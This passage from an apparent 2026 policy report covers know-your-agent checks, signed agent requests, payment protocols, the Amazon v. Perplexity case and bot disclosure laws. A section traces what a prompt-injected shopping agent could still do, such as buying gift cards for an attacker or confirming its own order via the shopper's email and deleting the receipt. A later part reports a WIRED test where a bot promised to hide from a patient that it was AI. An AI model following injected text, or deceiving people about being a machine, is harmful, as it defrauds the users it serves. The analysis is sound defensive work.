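Warner's register doesn't exist yet, so a shop must rely on private arrangements to find out whose agent is at its checkout. Payment networks and internet companies are building these as know-your-agent (KYA) checks. Loosemore, in the August 2026 briefing, divides KYA into two jobs. The service checks any evidence an agent presents of who runs it and what its user allowed. Before any important action, the service also puts limits on the action itself, and these work even when the agent presents no evidence.

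### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shopper wants running shoes and uses an agent that a start-up operates. The full set of checks would work like this:

1. The shopper grants the agent a delegation credential for up to €200 at one named shop within 24 hours.
2. The agent finds a pair for €140 and sends the shop an order. The start-up's key signs the request, and the credential travels with it.
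3. The shop checks the signature against the start-up's public key, which confirms who operates the agent.
4. The shop checks that the credential covers this order, and that it hasn't expired and the shopper hasn't cancelled it.
5. The shop applies its own limits. It might cap the number of orders in a day, or ask the shopper to confirm an order that is going to a new address.
6. The shop accepts the order and sends a receipt to the shopper, who can then cancel or dispute the purchase.

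If any check fails, the shop refuses the order and gives a reason.

Loosemore thinks most of this can run on businesses' existing login systems. The new problem is the first step, where someone has to turn a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check. That organisation can easily check "under €200" but not "comfortable, and nothing too garish", so the agent will always have some discretion that the credential doesn't cover.

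### What a hijacked agent can still do

If an attacker takes over the agent with a prompt injection in a product review, how much damage the agent can do depends on what the attacker tries.

| The agent's order | Operator's signature | Shopper's permission | Shop's own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €900 camera from the named shop | Passes | Stops it | Not needed |
| A €190 gift card, sent to the attacker | Passes | Passes, unless the credential names the goods | Stop it if gift cards need fresh confirmation |
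| Five €190 gift cards, one after another | Passes | Stops the second order if the shop keeps a running total | Stop it if there is a low enough daily cap |
| €190 of goods from a fake shop run by the attacker | Nobody checks it | Nobody checks it | There are none |

The signature is no defence against any of these orders, because the start-up's agent sent them. It does block a thief who has copied the shopper's credential but doesn't have the start-up's key. The shop can also use it to identify whom to contact afterwards.

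The permission check gives more protection because it limits the loss to €200, provided the shop keeps track of the agent's spending. Without it, the agent could spend whatever the shopper's saved card allows. But the merchant can't be the only one checking, as the fake shop shows, so the payment company also has to enforce the limits. For example, it can give the agent a card number that works only at the named shop and only up to €200. Loosemore points to early payment schemes that combine a signed instruction with a restricted means of payment.

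The gift card is the difficult case because the order falls within the agent's permission, so only the shop's own limits can stop it. The confirmation also has to reach the shopper through a channel the agent can't access. If the shop emails a link and the agent can read the shopper's email, the agent can confirm its own order and delete the receipt. A prompt in the shopper's banking app would be safer, as long as the agent can't operate the phone.

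### Signed web requests

The third step needs better evidence than ordinary web traffic provides. Browsers and bots identify themselves in a line of text called a user-agent string, which anyone can fake. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since many companies rent them from the same cloud providers. Meunier and Major (2026) propose in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that operators sign their bots' requests instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, and Major works at Google. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted their draft on 1 September 2026.

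Each signed request includes a web address where the operator publishes its public keys. The shop fetches the keys, checks the signature and remembers the address. When another request arrives under the same address, the shop can treat it as coming from the same operator and apply the same policy, such as a limit on requests per minute. The operator needs no one's approval to take part and no earlier relationship with the shop.

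A valid signature proves only that someone with one of the published keys signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Their protocol doesn't include delegation credentials, so a shop would have to get the shopper's permission some other way. An operator with a bad record can abandon its web address and start again under a new one. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

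The signature may also protect less of the order than a shop would expect. At a minimum, it covers the website's name and the address of the operator's keys. Anyone who obtained a request signed this way could reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Operators can extend the signature to cover the requested page and, with an extra step, the contents of the message. A shop that takes orders should insist on both, since the contents include the quantity and the delivery address.

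The August version of the draft by Meunier and Major has a useful privacy rule that forbids tying a signing key to an individual. A shop therefore can't use the start-up's key to follow one shopper from visit to visit. The rule suits companies with many customers better than someone who runs an agent at home, because a key with only one user identifies that user in practice.

### Visa's protocol and other payment schemes

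Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature but adds a check on the agent. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent for trust and reliability before the agent receives a signing key. The merchant then rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the agent's public key, as described in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*.

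A request also carries information for the merchant, which Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists:

- **Intent.** The agent indicates that it wants to buy a specific product or get details about it.
- **Recognition.** The merchant learns whether the shopper has an account or has dealt with it before.
- **Payment.** The agent can include payment details in a form that suits the merchant's checkout.

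The signature check shows that a request comes from an agent that Visa approved at some earlier date, though Visa tells merchants that it ensures the source is trustworthy. The stated intent doesn't help much with a hijacked agent, which could truthfully declare that it intends to buy a gift card. The recognition data let a shop apply loyalty discounts, but they also make it harder for a shopper to compare prices anonymously. Vetting does improve on plain signed requests, because an operator that Visa removed would have to pass the vetting again instead of just setting up a new web address.

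Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closer to the delegation credential in the example. The shopper signs a "mandate" that sets conditions such as a maximum price, and the merchant and payment company can use it as evidence of what the shopper allowed. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are working with Cloudflare on a system based on Web Bot Auth. Visa is trying to make its protocol compatible with others, including x402, the payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Electronic Payments International's *Visa introduces framework*.

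If this works, a shop could use much of the same software to check agents from several networks. That would be a considerable improvement, because Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for verifying agents use incompatible credentials and differ in whose approval they accept.

Neither Visa's three categories nor the required parts of a signed web request include the model an agent runs on. If one popular model kept following instructions in the same hidden text, shops would see scattered complaints about unrelated operators, and people might take a long time to connect them to the model's developer. Adding the model's name to receipts would take little effort and help find such patterns, though operators could misreport it.

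Adoption is hard to measure. Visa's introduction for merchants gives no count of approved agents or participating shops, and Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from generative AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base. Most of these visitors were people who had used AI for research and then clicked a link, and they were less likely to buy something than other visitors. Loosemore judges that agents are only beginning to pay for things on their own, so these schemes have not yet been seriously tested.

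### Why detecting undeclared agents is a weak defence

An agent that works inside the customer's own browser doesn't have to sign anything. Services could try to detect such agents from their behaviour, but when most visitors are human, even a fairly accurate detector mistakes many people for agents.

In a hypothetical example, a council's website has 10,000 sessions in a day, 500 of them from undeclared agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the humans.

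| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Humans | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All sessions | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged sessions (49%) are agents, so if the council blocked every flagged session, it would turn away more people than agents.

The general formula depends on the share of sessions that are agents (*p*), the share of agents the detector catches (*t*) and the share of humans it wrongly flags (*f*):

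P(agent | flagged) = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If agents made up only 1% of sessions, about 15% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of humans, 83% of its flags would be correct in the original example. It would still wrongly flag 95 people a day and miss 50 agents, probably including those whose operators had tried hardest to hide them.

Even perfect detection of agents wouldn't show the council whether a resident authorised the activity, which is what it most needs to know. If attackers had hijacked ten of the 500 agents and the other 490 were doing what residents asked, the detector would put all 500 in the same group. It would also miss a thief who logs in to someone's account by hand.

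A limit on the action deals with both the hijacked agents and the thief. If 60 sessions that day try to change the bank account that receives a benefit, the council can ask all 60 residents to confirm the change through a separate channel, without having to guess which sessions are human.

### Loosemore's advice to public services

For this reason, Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls an account, not as proof that a person pressed the button. Loosemore also asks services to prepare for two futures. In one, agents declare themselves and services can check their credentials. In the other, many agents are almost impossible to tell from humans, and credential checks cover only the agents that opt in or are required to use them.

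The briefing's diagram includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which can only work in the first future or at an entrance reserved for declared agents. An undeclared agent would use the entrance for humans. The limits on actions therefore have to apply to everyone, including people who have never used an agent.

A resident who has to confirm every small change will get annoyed or start approving requests without reading them, as NIST's staff warned about agents that ask permission at every step. Services should probably reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to undo, such as changing a bank account. A request for a housing repair usually doesn't need one, because the council can cancel it if it was a mistake.

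Public services also make many decisions that a spending cap doesn't fit. An agent that helps with a benefits application might misstate someone's income or leave out a medical condition. The applicant could confirm the form without noticing the mistake, which might only be discovered months later. A receipt and an easy way to correct the form would help more than a spending limit. Loosemore acknowledges not knowing whether the approach used in payments will carry over to benefits, health, housing and complaints.

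KYA also does little about the volume of requests. In an earlier opinion piece, Loosemore expected an "imminent explosion in demand" on public services. The August briefing found that AI had begun to add to the workload, but that people were still initiating the requests. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property tax valuations rose 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection may be legitimate, so checking the sender's permission wouldn't reduce the number, and the municipality would need more staff or fewer wrong valuations.

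Detection can still be useful when the response to a flag is mild. A service might slow down a suspicious session or ask an extra question. Either would be a minor nuisance for the 475 people in the example, but locking them out of their benefits would be much worse.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

All these schemes assume that honest operators want services to recognise their agents, but a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows that operators may have good reason to avoid recognition. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

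Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon also complained of privacy risks and a worse shopping experience. eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon said it had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers.

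Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. On appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

On 9 March 2026, Amazon won a temporary order from a district court in California barring Perplexity's shopping assistant from its store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court thought access could be illegal if the website had prohibited it, even when the user had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

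On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The CFAA applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one accessing Amazon, through their own computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

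The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating a legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. It also noted Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Shoppers could therefore breach those terms through their choice of browser. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, thinks a company that does more to run its users' agents could, at some undefined point, become the legally responsible party.

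Where that line falls matters for Comet because, as Ropes & Gray point out, its assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user. An agent that runs entirely in a company's data centre would be further from the facts of this case. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Services find those agents the hardest to tell apart from their users, so the court's reading of an anti-hacking law, which may well be right, favours the design that makes KYA most difficult.

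On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke Amazon's terms, and Comet may keep shopping on Amazon in the meantime.

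Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, so detection can work against a well-known product whose maker isn't trying very hard to hide it. Amazon hasn't said how many human shoppers it blocked by mistake.

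### Who decides which agents may act

Amazon says that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect each business's decision about whether to take part. Constantin quotes its spokesperson comparing this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants. The comparison is fair for a small restaurant, whose owner may have good reasons to refuse deliveries and whose customers can eat elsewhere, but it is less convincing for a company as large as Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant and earns money from ads that a customer's agent might skip. The Ninth Circuit found that barring Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

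Perplexity also had support from outside the shopping business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting it, together with Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued that journalists and researchers study platforms with tools that, like Comet, rely on users sharing access to their accounts. If a platform could use anti-hacking law against any tool it disliked, it could also stop people from investigating it.

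These objections about access also affect identification. If Perplexity had labelled its assistant, Amazon would have blocked it. If that is the usual result of declaring an agent, even honest operators will stop declaring theirs, and shops will lose the evidence that KYA depends on. A shop that wants agents to declare themselves has to offer something in return, such as faster service or at least fair consideration. Warner's bill would make the largest platforms admit the agents of registered providers, but smaller sites and payment networks would still decide for themselves which agents to accept.

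Payment networks could become gatekeepers for shopping agents. If most shops accepted only agents with a key from Visa or one of its rivals, a start-up that failed the vetting would struggle to sell a shopping agent. A network could also end an operator's business by withdrawing its key, perhaps faster than any regulator could act.

Some gatekeeping is hard to avoid, because vetting makes a signature informative. Anyone can sign requests under Web Bot Auth, so a signature is little evidence that the signer is honest. Visa's approval gives a shop better evidence because Visa can refuse it. Card networks already set rules for the businesses that accept their cards and have a strong interest in keeping fraud down, so they are plausible judges of which agents can handle money. They have less claim to decide which agents may read a web page or compare prices, where signed requests and a traffic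 limit would usually be enough.

Public services should be especially careful about relying on payment networks' approvals of agents. If a council rejects a resident's agent, the resident can't switch to another council the way a shopper can switch shops. If a council admitted only agents that a payment network had approved, a private company would in effect decide which software people could use to apply for housing. The council would do better to accept any agent with a valid permission from the resident and set its own limits on actions that could do real harm.

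Payment networks could publish their criteria, give reasons when they refuse an agent and let an independent body hear appeals. Letting shops accept approvals from several organisations would also help, so that one refusal didn't shut an agent out everywhere. These safeguards would matter much more if the law required businesses to verify every agent they deal with, as some legal scholars propose, because an agent that no approved body would vouch for could then do almost no lawful business.

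## Laws that make bots disclose themselves

Know-your-agent checks need software at both ends, but a restaurant worker who answers the phone has only the caller's voice to go on. Bot disclosure laws are meant for situations like this. They require whoever runs or sells a bot to make sure people know it is one. California passed the first US law of this kind in 2018, and a much broader rule has applied across the European Union since August 2026.

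### California's law of 2018

Californian lawmakers were worried about automated accounts that posed as people to sell things or sway elections. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), known as SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It makes this illegal, but only if five things are true:

1. There is a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person.
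2. Someone uses the bot to communicate online with another person in California. "Online" covers public websites and apps, including social networks.
3. The user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message.
5. The user wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

The first condition is open to dispute. ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' publication, gives the example of a customer service account that asks a few automated questions before an employee takes over. Such an account might not count as a bot.

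The third and fourth conditions are harder to meet because they require two deceptions. Suppose a shop's bot calls itself Emma and recommends a blender. If everything it says about the blender is true, the shop has misled the customer about what Emma is, but arguably not about the content of the message. If Emma claims to have used the blender for years, the shop has probably misled the customer about both. A prosecutor would still have to show that the shop intended to do so, which is often hard to prove, according to DLA Piper (2026).

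Anyone who discloses their bot is not liable under SB 1001. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would be unlikely to count. Other laws still apply, and a seller who discloses a bot can break false advertising rules if the bot makes false claims about a product.

The law places no duties on the companies that host bots. Earlier versions of the bill would have made platforms accept reports of bots from users, investigate them within 72 hours and send details to the state's attorney general, according to Epiq, a legal services company. The final law exempts service providers of online platforms, which it defines as sites with at least ten million monthly US users. In the enacted text, this threshold matters only for the exemption, so a bot on a small website can also break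 the law, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) describes the whole law as limited to the larger platforms.

SB 1001 also doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains that individuals can't sue under it, but the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation through the state's Unfair Competition Law. More than seven years later, there appears to be no public report of anyone enforcing it. This is probably because the intent test is too demanding and nobody has the job of looking for violations, though widespread compliance could also explain it. Prosecutors also have easier options. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general mostly use older laws against AI products, and those laws cover a false claim whether a human or a machine makes it.

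A 2025 California bill would have fixed much of this. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 410*, dropped the intent test and would have required anyone using a bot that could pass for human to disclose it at first contact and make sure it answered truthfully when asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

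### Article 50 and the newer state laws

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies regardless of intent. It covers the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it.

The disclosure rule has exceptions for some police uses and for cases where it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the second exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies might seem human doesn't. One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders for riskier uses such as AI companions or financial advice. Calling the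 bot an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions is not enough. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the EU AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU recently postponed several other parts of the Act. Some duties under Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, start later. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August and 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors work together. It is too early for much of an enforcement record.

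US states have chosen narrower rules. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, Utah originally required disclosure at the start of an interaction only in certain regulated occupations, and a later amendment required any supplier using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it on request. Maine requires disclosure when a reasonable consumer could think they were dealing with a person. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* notes that Maine's law doesn't specify when or how often to disclose. New York and California have separate laws for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law requires the disclosure to be repeated at intervals, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), and users can sue under California's, according to Perkins Coie.

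| Law | Who must disclose | To whom and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 (2019) | Anyone using a bot deceptively for sales or votes | The person contacted; no set time | Up to $2,500 per violation, through another law |
| EU, Article 50(1) (2026) | Provider of the AI system | Anyone who deals with it directly, by first contact | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
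| Utah | Some regulated professions; suppliers using generative AI | Clients at the outset; consumers who ask | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine (2025) | Businesses using chatbots | Consumers who might think it is human; no set time | Counts as an unfair trade practice |
| New York, companions (2025) | Operator | Users, at the start and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, companions (2026) | Operator | Users who might be misled; known minors also every three hours | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |

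Laws on companion chatbots are spreading fastest. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine are due to start in 2027. Legislators in some states evidently don't expect labels alone to protect children, and have added other requirements. A New York law signed in October 2026 bars companies from offering twelve categories of chatbot features to minors or to users whose age they haven't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). California now requires risk assessments for companion chatbots available to children, as Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports.

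The federal government may block some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

### One phone call and one email

Suppose an events company uses a start-up's agent to organise a dinner. The agent phones a restaurant in a convincing human voice and books a private room for twelve. Then it emails a wine supplier to order thirty bottles and signs the message "Alex".

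If the restaurant and supplier are in Lyon, Article 50 covers both contacts. The Commission's guidelines suggest a spoken statement at the start of a call and a label at the top of an email. Under the guidelines, agents should also disclose whom they act for, so the restaurant should hear that an AI is calling for the events company. As the provider, the start-up has to design the agent to do this.

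In California, SB 1001 probably doesn't require the company to disclose the bot. A phone call doesn't take place on a public website or app, and a private email probably doesn't either. Even if the email counted, the order is genuine, so the company is hiding the machine without deceiving the supplier about the content. An older Californian rule on automated calls is stricter. Before the recording plays, a natural voice must give the business's name, address and telephone number, and disclose any artificial voice in the recording. But the rule covers prerecorded messages, so it may not apply to an agent that holds a conversation.

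Utah's and Maine's laws don't help the restaurant either, because they protect consumers who deal with a business, and here the AI is acting for the customer. If a diner called the restaurant and the restaurant's AI answered, Maine's law could require disclosure when the voice might pass for human, and Utah's could if the diner asked. The companion laws don't apply to either call. US legislators mostly had companies' chatbots in mind, rather than agents that act for buyers.

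The recipient might also be another agent. The EU guidelines exclude background exchanges between machines if the output isn't meant to reach a person. But the start-up can't know in advance whether a human will answer the restaurant's phone. Under the guidelines, agents should therefore identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person, which would include this call even if the restaurant's AI answers. The email needs its label for the same reason, since an employee might read it after the supplier's software has processed the order.

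The US laws cover this in much less detail. SB 1001 defines "person" to include companies, so a message to the supplier's ordering software could arguably count as communication with the supplier. In Utah, if a consumer's agent asks a shop's chatbot whether it is human, it is unclear whether that would count as the consumer asking.

### What disclosure does to sales, cooperation and persuasion

Luo and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on sales in 2019, before current models existed. They studied sales calls that offered customers a loan renewal. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports their finding that undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones, but that disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

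Tannenbaum's field trial suggests that a labelled bot can now sell well. Tannenbaum works for the company behind Javo, a sales agent that introduces itself as "an AI shopping assistant". Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned visitors on 20 websites with staffed live chat to Javo, human staff or other options. Among visitors who sent at least one message, 11.26% of those assigned to Javo made a purchase, made a booking or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those assigned to human staff.

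However, every conversation with Javo carried the label, so the trial can't isolate the label's effect. The comparison also leaves out visitors who saw the label and left without writing a message. Javo did raise revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent, counting visitors who ignored it. A labeled agent can evidently still sell on a website, where many visitors expect a chatbot. Disclosure may still reduce sales on the phone, where people expect a person.

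People also seem to cooperate differently with a declared machine. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people cooperated more with bots when the bots passed for human. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of declared identity in *When Trust Collides*. They had 30 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets five and the cooperator gets none. Each participant played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. The declared identity had a significant effect on most of the behaviour they measured, though 30 participants are too few to give a reliable estimate of its size.

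Persuasion seems much less sensitive to the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the disclosure differed:

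| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the participants who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if people believed they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which AI dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human, so the label might not make much difference even then.

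Disclosing the purpose doesn't always work either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers added a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot, the figure was 55.5%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference from the UK experiment is that participants there could read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, which is more alarming than a familiar advertising label.

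These results weaken the case for disclosure as a defence against manipulation. But people may want to know they are talking to a machine for other reasons, such as deciding what to tell it. The loan experiment also shows why a voluntary rule would fail, because companies have a strong reason not to disclose when doing so loses them most of their sales.

### Free speech and anonymity

EFF objected to early versions of SB 1001, partly because platforms would have had to decide whether to take accounts down or label them as bots. In a later letter on AB 410, EFF opposed requiring all bots to disclose themselves, and the Assembly committee discusses that letter in detail. EFF argued that people write chatbots, so a chatbot's words can be human speech delivered through a program. It said that forcing every bot to carry a label would therefore compel speech, which the First Amendment to the US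 Constitution restricts, and it saw no significant public interest in labelling bots that aren't malicious or deceptive.

The committee replied that this describes an old scripted chatbot better than a modern language model, whose sentences aren't chosen by its programmers. It cited an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote that technology may weaken the link between an AI's output and a human's right to speak. The committee also pointed out that labelling a bot doesn't restrict what else it can say, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements.

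This answer works well for the blender shop but is weaker for someone who carefully instructs a bot to express their own political views, as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues have argued. Courts can also be strict with laws that restrict political speech. MultiState reports that a federal judge blocked California's law on election deepfakes in 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". That law restricted deceptive content, which goes further than requiring a bot label, but the decision suggests that a disclosure law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it covers commerce than if it covers elections. SB 1001's intent test was meant to protect speech, but it also made the law very hard to enforce.

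The campaign group Oakland Privacy worried about anonymity, which whistleblowers and people at risk of harassment often rely on. One of its members once ran an openly automated Twitter account that reported whenever a local council was due to discuss surveillance technology. A label wouldn't have harmed that account, since "this is a bot" reveals nothing about the owner. Enforcement could be a greater threat to anonymity, because if platforms made every suspicious account prove that it wasn't a bot, people who don't run bots might have to show identity documents to keep posting.

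### Finding bots that stay silent

The people who most want to deceive can most easily break a disclosure law. The Assembly committee cites research in which bots built on models like ChatGPT evaded social networks' detection, and most of the 1,000 participants in a related study couldn't tell the bots' posts from human ones. Better detectors would be of limited help because they would still mistake many humans for bots.

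If people get used to hearing "I'm an AI" at the start of a call, they may assume that a caller who doesn't say it is human, which would help bots that don't disclose themselves. The committee hoped for the opposite, that frequent disclosures would make people more alert to machines. Both effects are plausible, and the experiments above don't test either.

Regulators can avoid much of the detection problem by testing products instead of searching for individual bots. They could buy the start-up's calling agent, have it ring a test number and ask whether it is human. In 2024, *WIRED* ran a similar test on a customer service bot from Bland AI and easily got it to promise that a patient would never know she was talking to an AI. Article 50 suits this approach because it regulates how providers design their systems, and anyone can complain to the authorities about a violation. Under SB 1001,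 an investigator would also have to prove what the bot's user intended.

Product testing doesn't work for an agent that a fraudster builds at home and never sells. The law then mainly adds another offence to charge once investigators have found the fraudster by other means.

### Who answers for the machine

Suppose the party of twelve never turns up and the restaurant wants to charge for the empty room. If the agent that made the booking said only that it was an AI, the restaurant doesn't know whom to bill. A fraudster can use the same label as an honest company. Under SB 1001, "I'm a bot" would be a complete disclosure, because the law doesn't require an agent ID, an entry in a register or any other link to a person.

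The Commission's guidelines do better by asking for the name of the person or company the agent acts for, but a fraudster's agent could give somebody else's name. As a possible solution, the guidelines mention that agents could carry verifiable credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets. These would tie an agent to the person or company it acts for, which the label does not do. For now the credentials are only a suggestion, and a provider could argue that Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI.

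Naming the principal also removes some of the privacy that a bare label preserves. An events company has little reason to object, but someone whose agent rings several clinics about a medical condition might. In such cases, the start-up could act as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues proposed, giving its own name and a booking reference instead of the customer's name.

None of these laws requires the agent to name its underlying model, so a fault shared by several agents is hard to trace to the model's developer, as it is with most of the registers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the twelve state laws on companion chatbots hold the operator responsible whatever model the chatbot uses. That gives users someone to complain to. Article 50 doesn't directly cover general-purpose models, but the Commission encourages their developers to help with disclosure,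 and says this may be part of the separate duty to reduce risks from the most powerful models.

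## Self-hosted agents on OpenClaw and Moltbook

Disclosure laws mostly address businesses that sell or run bots, but OpenClaw is a free program that people install on their own machines, so the only operator may be a private individual. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 and renamed it twice in January 2026, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. That same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site reserved for agents. Security firms and academics then tried to count the agents, but their totals differed enormously, partly because they were counting different things.

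### How a self-hosted agent works

OpenClaw is a program that runs in the background and passes work to a separate AI model. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes its three main parts. A gateway manages connections and runs tools, "skills" are text files that explain how to do particular jobs, and a "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist.

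According to João Cruz of the security firm Bitsight, the owner installs OpenClaw on an old laptop, a small hobby computer or a rented server, then connects it to a model provider. To make the agent useful, the owner also gives it access to email, chat apps, files and other accounts (Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that the agent therefore holds its owner's keys and passwords, which makes it an attractive target.

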